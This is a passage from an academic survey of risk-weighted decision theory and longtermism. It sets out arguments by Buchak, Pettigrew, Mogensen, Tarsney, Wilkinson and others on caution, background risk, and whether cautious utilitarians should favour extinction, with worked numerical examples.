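The choices don't have to resemble one another. Zhao bases the principle on a theorem in expected utility theory, where an agent counts as extraordinarily risk-averse if losses become worse for her exponentially or faster. For example, if each dollar lost made things four times as bad, she would rather lose $5 for certain than take a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing $10. Wilkinson proves similar results for Buchak's rule, provided the risk function is continuous.

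Even so, an agent who prefers the whole series doesn't automatically have a reason to take any one gamble in it. Suppose she knows she will refuse the last gamble. Then the one before it is effectively the last, so she refuses that as well, and by the same reasoning she refuses every earlier gamble. Thoma notes that this reasoning requires the agent to know which gamble is the last, which people rarely know in real life.

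Zhao answers with *resolute choice*, the view that a person should choose the best plan for her whole life and then stick to it, even at steps she would refuse if she considered them on their own. For choices spread over many people, Zhao proposes a version of rule consequentialism in which each person follows the rule that would give the best prospect if everybody followed it.

An official might ask why a rule that is good for the group should bind her when she can't control what the others do. Zhao replies that she would be making an unjustified exception of herself and so failing to treat the others as equals. But this isn't obviously unfair, because an official who plays safe gains nothing at the others' expense. Zhao argues similarly that, within a single life, someone who drops her long-term plan whenever it becomes unattractive isn't thinking of herself as one person over time.

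Zhao concedes that resolute choice gives someone near the end of life, with few decisions left, no reason to maximize expected value. An older official and a younger one could therefore have different obligations in the same emergency. Zhao compares this to promising, where past commitments also affect what a person should do now. Stefánsson is less sure that it is rational to stick to a plan against one's present preferences, but points out that societies can bind themselves, as when legislators bar themselves from interfering with a central bank's interest rate.

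Buchak's altruist may not need a plan or a rule, because she cares about the total number of people saved, and other officials' gambles already affect that total. Suppose two of them have taken the risky response and nobody yet knows the results. Under p², her own risky response would now add 406 lives to the value of the overall prospect, and the safe one would add 400. She should therefore take the risk, whatever she thinks of resolute choice.

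### Risks that are there anyway

Stefánsson's other formal argument generalizes this. The planner considers a single gamble, again with even chances of −1 and +2, alongside all the risks society will face whatever she does. In the example, total wellbeing without the gamble will be −5, 0, 100, 200 or 205, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Under the p² rule, this future is worth 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so she accepts. If she were certain the total would otherwise be 100, she would refuse, because the gamble would lower the value to 99.75. The background risk changes her choice because it mostly determines whether the world ends up among its better or worse possibilities, so the gamble's own spread hardly matters.

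Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) derives a stronger result from background uncertainty. It uses stochastic dominance, so it applies to people with any degree of caution, as long as their risk functions are strictly increasing. On its own, taking Stefánsson's gamble doesn't dominate refusing it, because only refusal guarantees at least 0. But once the rest of the world is uncertain enough, refusal no longer guarantees any minimum, and the option with the higher expected value can become dominant.

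Both the shape and the width of the uncertainty matter. Suppose the value of the status quo follows a double exponential distribution, in which each further step from the centre cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. If its average distance from the centre is at least about 2.1 units, taking the gamble dominates refusing it. Losing 1 unit raises the chance that the world falls below any very bad level, but gaining 2 units lowers that chance by more. On a bell curve, the tails thin out faster and faster, so the possible loss always matters more at sufficiently bad levels, and taking the gamble never dominates. The required spread grows with the stakes. If the gamble could lose a million units or gain two million, the average distance would have to be about 2.1 million.

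Buchak accepts Tarsney's result and adds that the possible outcomes of the status quo will be less spread out for someone who focuses on a particular issue, cause or place. That is true, but a donor who looks only at one cause is no longer trying to do the most total good, which is the aim Buchak's paper assumes.

### One's choice as evidence about other people's

In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that a single decision can amount to a long series of decisions. Wilkinson's related work had support from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, but this paper doesn't argue for longtermism. Its argument is for people who accept evidential decision theory, under which we judge an act by everything we would learn from choosing it, including facts we cannot change. Under the rival causal theory, we count only what the act would bring about.

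The universe probably contains very many agents who resemble us and face choices with similar stakes. If I take a safe option, that is some evidence that many of them are doing the same. An evidentialist who cares impartially about everyone must therefore compare many copies of the safe option with many copies of the risky one. With enough independent copies, caution fades just as it does for the hundred patients.

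For any finite number of copies, some people will be cautious enough to refuse the risky option. Wilkinson's stronger version uses the fact that several leading theories in cosmology imply an infinite universe with infinitely many such agents. To compare two infinite worlds, one can start at any point, add up the difference in value within a certain distance, and keep increasing the distance. If the risky option has the higher expected value, then with probability 1 the world in which everyone takes it will have the higher total beyond some distance. Anyone who prefers a better outcome to a worse one should then choose the risky option, however cautious they are.

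This conclusion depends on several assumptions besides evidential decision theory:

- Value adds up across space and time, and distant events count as much as nearby ones.
- Our choices are evidence about what others do, over and above the evidence in our desires.
- More agents tend to choose as we do than tend to choose the opposite.
- The stakes of each choice are limited, and the results of other agents' choices become less and less correlated with ours the further away they are.

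Wilkinson thinks a 0.001 probability that the universe is infinite would be enough for the argument, unless someone's risk function gives no weight to a chance that small. Wilkinson leaves open what to conclude, and a reader who finds risk neutrality absurd can take the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory.

### When everyone shares one future

Extinction would happen to everyone at once, so it is a hard case for any argument that relies on independent gambles. The table shows how much independence matters. It applies the p² rule to Buchak's three programmes, with the same numbers as before, and compares a single world with a hundred worlds whose fates are independent.

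| Programme | Gain for one world | Gain per world for a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Steady increase | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential lottery | 0.11 | 0.91 |

Caution mostly fades with a hundred worlds, but not with a hundred donors in one world. If each donor raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.0001, together they raise it from 0.05 to 0.06, and their combined gift is still worth only 0.11. Insurance likewise keeps nearly all of its advantage. So bundling removes neither Buchak's discount on colonising Mars nor the extra weight she gives to preventing catastrophe.

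Stefánsson says that neither of the formal arguments covers gambles that risk extinction. Looking further ahead can make a planner more averse to such gambles. Suppose she is offered an even chance of gaining 2 units or of extinction, which would mean no further gambles and a total of 0. If she looks only two ordinary gambles ahead, she would refuse that pair, so extinction would deprive her of nothing. The p² rule then values the extinction gamble at 0.5, and she accepts it. If she looks a hundred gambles ahead, accepting is worth about 11 and refusing about 41.5, so she refuses.

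Zhao concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a decision whose stakes far exceed those of all the others. On longtermist assumptions, the clearest example is a decision that affects the risk of extinction. Wilkinson thinks such exceptions are enough to keep Buchak's theory distinct from expected value theory. Two theories may agree about almost all our decisions and still differ on the most important ones, such as a political leader's decision whether to start a war.

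Wilkinson's evidential argument can avoid the swamping problem. Humanity has only one future, but if countless other civilisations face similar dangers, their futures could serve as the hundred worlds. But the argument assumes that correlations fade with distance. If a technology is deadly because of how physics or biology works, a strategy that fails here for that reason will fail in every distant galaxy too. The argument works better for dangers that depend on local luck, such as whether a particular crisis leads to war.

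Tarsney's result doesn't assume evidential decision theory or the existence of similar civilisations, and it can apply to some very long shots. Suppose, with numbers like Evie's, that a donor can either save a quarter of a life for certain or buy a 10^-24 chance of 10^30 extra lives. If the rest of the world's value follows the double exponential distribution, with an average distance from the centre of at least 2.5 × 10^23 lives, the long shot stochastically dominates the certain benefit. That threshold is the certain benefit divided by the chance of the prize. A bigger prize doesn't lower it, which fits Tarsney's aim of keeping most of what is plausible in expected-value reasoning without its most extreme demands.

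Uncertainty on that scale would have to come from something other than whether humanity gets its wonderful future, perhaps from uncertainty about life elsewhere in the universe. Someone could well be that uncertain if they add up value everywhere, but not if they count only what happens on Earth in the next few centuries.

The requirement becomes much harder to meet if survival could also turn out terribly, the possibility on which Pettigrew bases his argument that cautious longtermists should favour extinction. Suppose survival is equally likely to be worth −10^30 or +2 × 10^30 lives, and extinction is worth 0. This is Stefánsson's gamble with much larger stakes. For a better chance of survival to be dominant, the average distance would have to be about 2.1 × 10^30 lives, so the rest of the universe would have to be at least as uncertain as humanity's own future. With less background uncertainty,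 a sufficiently cautious person can still prefer extinction.

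## Caution on behalf of people who may never exist

Whether a cautious person should prefer extinction depends partly on how cautious she is. Buchak thinks people who choose on behalf of others must often be very cautious, whatever their own attitude to risk. Her critics focus on how this applies to future people, whose attitudes to risk are unknown and many of whom will exist only in some outcomes.

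### The Risk Principle

In 2017 Buchak proposed the *Risk Principle*, a rule for choosing on behalf of one other person. If we know that person's attitude to risk, we should use it. Otherwise we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends the rule by asking what the other person could fault us for. If every reasonable person would take a risk, nobody can reasonably complain that we took it. If we know someone would take it himself, he can't complain either. For example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts and be late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time. Buchak admits that she can't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too little.

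Her rough guess is that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what counts as "within reason". That makes r(0.5) = 1/6, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 17. Under the p² rule, the same chance is worth 25, which is well within the limit. Caring only about the worst outcome is unreasonable.

Because we don't know future people's attitudes, Buchak derives a *Future Risk-Avoidance Principle*. When a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give its worse possible consequences much more weight, relative to their probability, than its better ones.

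Her example is a choice about carbon emissions. Without emission limits, each future person has a 5% chance of drastic warming, valued at −10,000, and a 95% chance of an outcome valued at 500. Limits reduce the chance of drastic warming to 1% but lower the value of the other outcome to 0. Having no limits gives the higher expected value, −25 against −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is near Buchak's limit for risk aversion, emission limits give the higher risk-weighted value, about −248 against −764. Present people may prefer to have no limits, but Buchak argues that their preferences can't outweigh those of a group that is at least as large and has more at stake.

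### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses a similar principle to argue that total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total welfare, should hasten human extinction. He circulated the argument as a working paper in 2022 and published it in *The Monist* in 2024. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
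|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. Either way, the other three futures keep their relative probabilities. The next table breaks down the effect of giving to the Happy Future Fund, in millions of units.

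| Effect of the gift | Expected value | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +0.02 |
| Survival at a middling level or better more likely | +1 | +2 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10 | −20 |
| Total | +1,001 | −18 |

A gift to the Quiet End Foundation has almost exactly the opposite effect, so a donor who uses p² should choose it. Pettigrew gets the same ranking with r(p) = p^1.5, and with his numbers any exponent above about 1.41 produces it. The conclusion therefore requires much less caution than Buchak considers reasonable.

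This is consistent with Buchak's finding that cautious donors favour existential insurance, which appeals to them because it makes the worst outcome less likely. In Pettigrew's model, the worst outcome is the long miserable future, and extinction is a middle outcome far above it, so hastening extinction is a form of insurance. If we remove the miserable future from the model, extinction becomes the worst outcome, and the Happy Future Fund gains 2 million units under p².

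Pettigrew's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If that probability were below about 1 in 100 million, a tenth of his figure, the Happy Future Fund would rank higher under p². His conclusion is more robust in other respects, and holds for any probability of extinction, for example. Art and science might also make the long happy future better without making the miserable one worse, but to change the ranking they would have to make the happy future nearly three times as good under p^1.5, and about 900 times as good under p².

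So far the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew describes eight climbers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section and has no time to consult the others. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when a choice might harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones.

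Unlike Buchak, he takes inconclusive evidence about people's attitudes to risk into account. For example, he thinks we may take a risk on an acquaintance's behalf if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. But most people today are risk-averse and their descendants probably will be too, so he expects their combined attitude to risk to be cautious enough to favour extinction.

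Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism and doesn't advise anyone to act on it. He says he doesn't know what to conclude overall, and expects many readers to take the result as evidence against the longtermist's account of value or against consequentialist ethics.

### Total welfare or each person's prospects

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk doesn't support such conclusions. The argument starts from a complication Buchak credited to Snowden, which is whether to combine across people or across outcomes first. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies a risk function to the totals. We could instead apply Buchak's rule to each person's own prospects and then add up the results. For a fixed group of people and agreed probabilities, both methods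 give the same answer if we use expected value, but they can give different answers if we use a convex risk function.

Mogensen shows this with a hundred-ticket lottery that uses Allais's prizes and affects two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. In the table, $1 million is worth 1 to each of them and $5 million is worth 2. The last column applies p² to each person's own prospects.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Value to that person |
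|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both people prefer F, and their values sum to 1.02 for F and 1.0022 for E. But total welfare is the same under E and F whichever ticket comes up. It is 3 for tickets 90–99 and 1 for the rest. If we apply the p² risk weighting to total welfare, E and F are both worth 1.02.

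Mogensen thinks anyone moved by Buchak's reasons for the Risk Principle should choose F. Those reasons concern what we can justify to each person, and each person would choose F for themselves. Choosing E would resemble paternalism, since we would be acting for their sake while overriding their reasonable view of how to pursue their good.

Consequentialists, who think the value of outcomes alone determines what we ought to do, can't share this preference for F. Whichever ticket comes up, E and F leave the same number of people at the same welfare levels, and differ only in who has which level. This is a problem for Pettigrew's argument for everyone, which requires total utilitarians to accept a principle whose rationale conflicts with their view. His argument for cautious donors avoids this objection because it uses the donor's own attitude to risk.

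Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, replies to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. A utilitarian knows what she wants to bring about, but she can't choose under uncertainty without probabilities and an attitude to risk. Suppose Asa gives the stock market a 50% chance of rising and Bea gives it 25%, and both views are reasonable on the same evidence. Adding up welfare doesn't settle whose probabilities to use, so the utilitarian may look for ones she can justify to them both. Pettigrew thinks the utilitarian should choose a risk function the same way. She owes people a justification for these inputs, but not primarily for the decision that follows from them.

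Pettigrew accepts that a utilitarian may go against everyone's wishes. Suppose a gamble gives 5 units of welfare to Asa if the market rises and 5 to Bea if it doesn't, while the safe option gives each of them 2. If both are cautious enough, they prefer the safe option. The utilitarian still picks the gamble, because it is certain to produce a total of 5, while the safe option produces 4. Pettigrew says she can explain to them that each was considering only their own welfare, while she was considering the total.

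In the published paper, Mogensen answers that if several risk functions are equally good for pursuing the best outcomes, a consequentialist has no reason to favour the one the affected people have. Any reason to favour it must come from an ideal of respect, and any appealing ideal of that kind would also require us to choose F. We couldn't defend E to Afryea and Beom-seok by saying that it does as well as possible by their own risk function. E and F tie under *every* risk function, so this defence doesn't depend on theirs in particular.

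Pettigrew's explanation is easier to accept for Asa and Bea, where overriding their wishes adds a unit of welfare, than for Afryea and Beom-seok, where it adds nothing. A utilitarian could use unanimous preferences to break ties. But if E gave one of them a penny more, the utilitarian would have to choose E even though both still wanted F.

### People who exist in only some outcomes

Someone who isn't a consequentialist could still judge choices by the sum of each person's risk-weighted prospects. Mogensen further objects that this sum is undefined for choices about the long-run future. A person has no welfare level in an outcome where she never exists, so we can't apply Buchak's formula to her prospects. Most of the people in Pettigrew's long happy future would exist only in that future. Buchak's climate example has a similar difficulty, because it compares two policies for a single group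 of future people, but different policies will lead to different people being born.

We could count only those who are certain to exist and treat effects on everyone else as a more impersonal part of morality. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but respect for attitudes to risk would then have little bearing on the long-run future.

Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists has a welfare level of zero. If they are right, everyone's prospects are defined and Mogensen's objection fails. Mogensen finds the idea incredible and compares it to the claim that logic has a temperature.

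Combining the zero view with p² also gives a strange result. Suppose a couple will have exactly one of a million equally likely children, and that child's life will be worth 50. Each possible child has a one-in-a-million chance of 50 and otherwise gets zero, so the children's prospects add up to only 0.00005. If the life would instead be worth −50, they add up to about −100. A bad life would therefore count for double its value and a good life for almost nothing, even though the couple are certain to have a child.

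Mogensen also considers a repair that doesn't assign welfare to people who never exist. For each possible population, we work out each member's risk-weighted prospects, assuming that population exists, and add them up. We then apply Buchak's rule again, this time to the uncertainty about which population will exist. If the population is fixed, this gives the same answer as adding up each person's risk-weighted prospects.

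Timothy Luke Williamson supplied a counterexample with three equally likely states. A dash means that the person never exists.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

H differs from G only in giving Csaba a life worth living in state 3. Each state of G has a different population, so we use the state totals of 4, 10 and 10. Under p², G is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. States 2 and 3 of H have the same population, so we first value each person's prospects across those two states. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, worth 0.25. These values sum to 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56.

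Adding a good life therefore makes the gamble look much worse. This happens because caution is applied twice, first within a population and then between populations. Buchak's theory rules this out, since it requires us to apply the rule to final outcomes. If we apply p² once to total welfare, H is slightly ahead, at 6.78, but this is the earlier method, which treats E and F as equals. Mogensen claims only that no known principle handles both kinds of case acceptably, and doesn't prove that every repair must fail.

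### Other people's attitudes and better uses of caution

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should guide us at all. On Buchak's account, such an attitude is a judgment about how to pursue one's goals. If it doesn't reflect the person's best interest, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to it unless we are the person's legal proxy or elected representative. If it does, we face the same conflict as with E and F, where everyone has an interest in one option but an impartial chooser should find both equally good.

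They explain the climbing case by a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Buchak can accept some of this explanation, because she is willing to let consent replace knowledge of a person's attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that our choices can affect which attitudes to risk future people have. Suppose a woman can have a child now, with an even chance of a life worth 10 or 0, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be worth 4. The first child would be cautious and the second would like risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice. The first child's attitude favours waiting, because with r(p) = p² the gamble is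 worth 2.5. The second child's attitude favours having the first, because with r(p) = √p the gamble is worth about 7.1.

We could avoid this by judging each option by the attitude to risk of the child it would produce. But that would imply that a parent should sometimes raise a child in a slightly worse place because children there grow up to like risk, and so rate their uncertain prospects more highly.

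These cases are a bigger problem for Pettigrew than for Buchak, because he combines the attitudes to risk that people will actually have, while she uses one default attitude for everyone whose attitude we don't know. She faces the conflict only if we can predict the attitudes our choices will produce.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that, even if we should be very cautious, it would be better to avoid a miserable future by working directly against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, than by hastening extinction. In Pettigrew's model, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by about one in a trillion and has an overall value of 18 million under p². Moving the same amount of probability from the miserable future to the middling one is worth 20 million, and it also raises expected value. The model doesn't show whether a donor could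 achieve that for the same money. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that people are unlikely to die out voluntarily, and that the realistic routes to extinction, such as war, climate change or dangerous AI, would also make a miserable future more likely.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which Buchak's rule favours going extinct too soon. Two planets share a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100 each. With the risk function p², this gamble is worth −2 for one planet, so a cautious humanity prefers extinction, worth 0. It can end itself now, leaving the other planet to the gamble, or wait for a 50% chance to prevent civilisation there as well. Going extinct now is worth −2, but waiting is worth −15.5, because waiting halves the probability of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet but reduces the weight on utopia by three quarters and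 the weight on dystopia by less than half. Humanity therefore gives up a chance to prevent a gamble it considers unacceptable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to reject Buchak's rule.

### Buchak's latest position

In her *Jack Smart Lecture* at the Australian National University on 30 July 2026, Buchak returned to the asymmetry that she couldn't explain in 2019. She asked why it is wrong to expose someone to a risk without consent but permissible to deny them an equally large chance of benefit, and she conceded that the principle of caution needs a justification. Her solution connects risks taken for another person with the distribution of benefits among people, as she had done at a conference earlier that month.

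Buchak had already used this connection in 2017, when she argued from the Risk Principle that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. She now thinks the principles for risk and for distribution support each other. For example, if worse-off people have a stronger claim to our help, the reason may be similar to the reason a person's worse possible outcomes count for more than the better ones. Buchak told the conference that there are several ways to fill in the resulting principle, one of which she prefers.

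In the lecture, Buchak also defended the connection against a worry from the literature, which her abstract doesn't identify. No text of either talk appears to be public, and no published answer from Buchak to Mogensen has turned up. Her connection would help explain why we should be cautious on behalf of a person who will exist whatever we do. To answer Mogensen, she would also have to say how it applies to someone who will exist only if we make a particular choice, or only if we are lucky.
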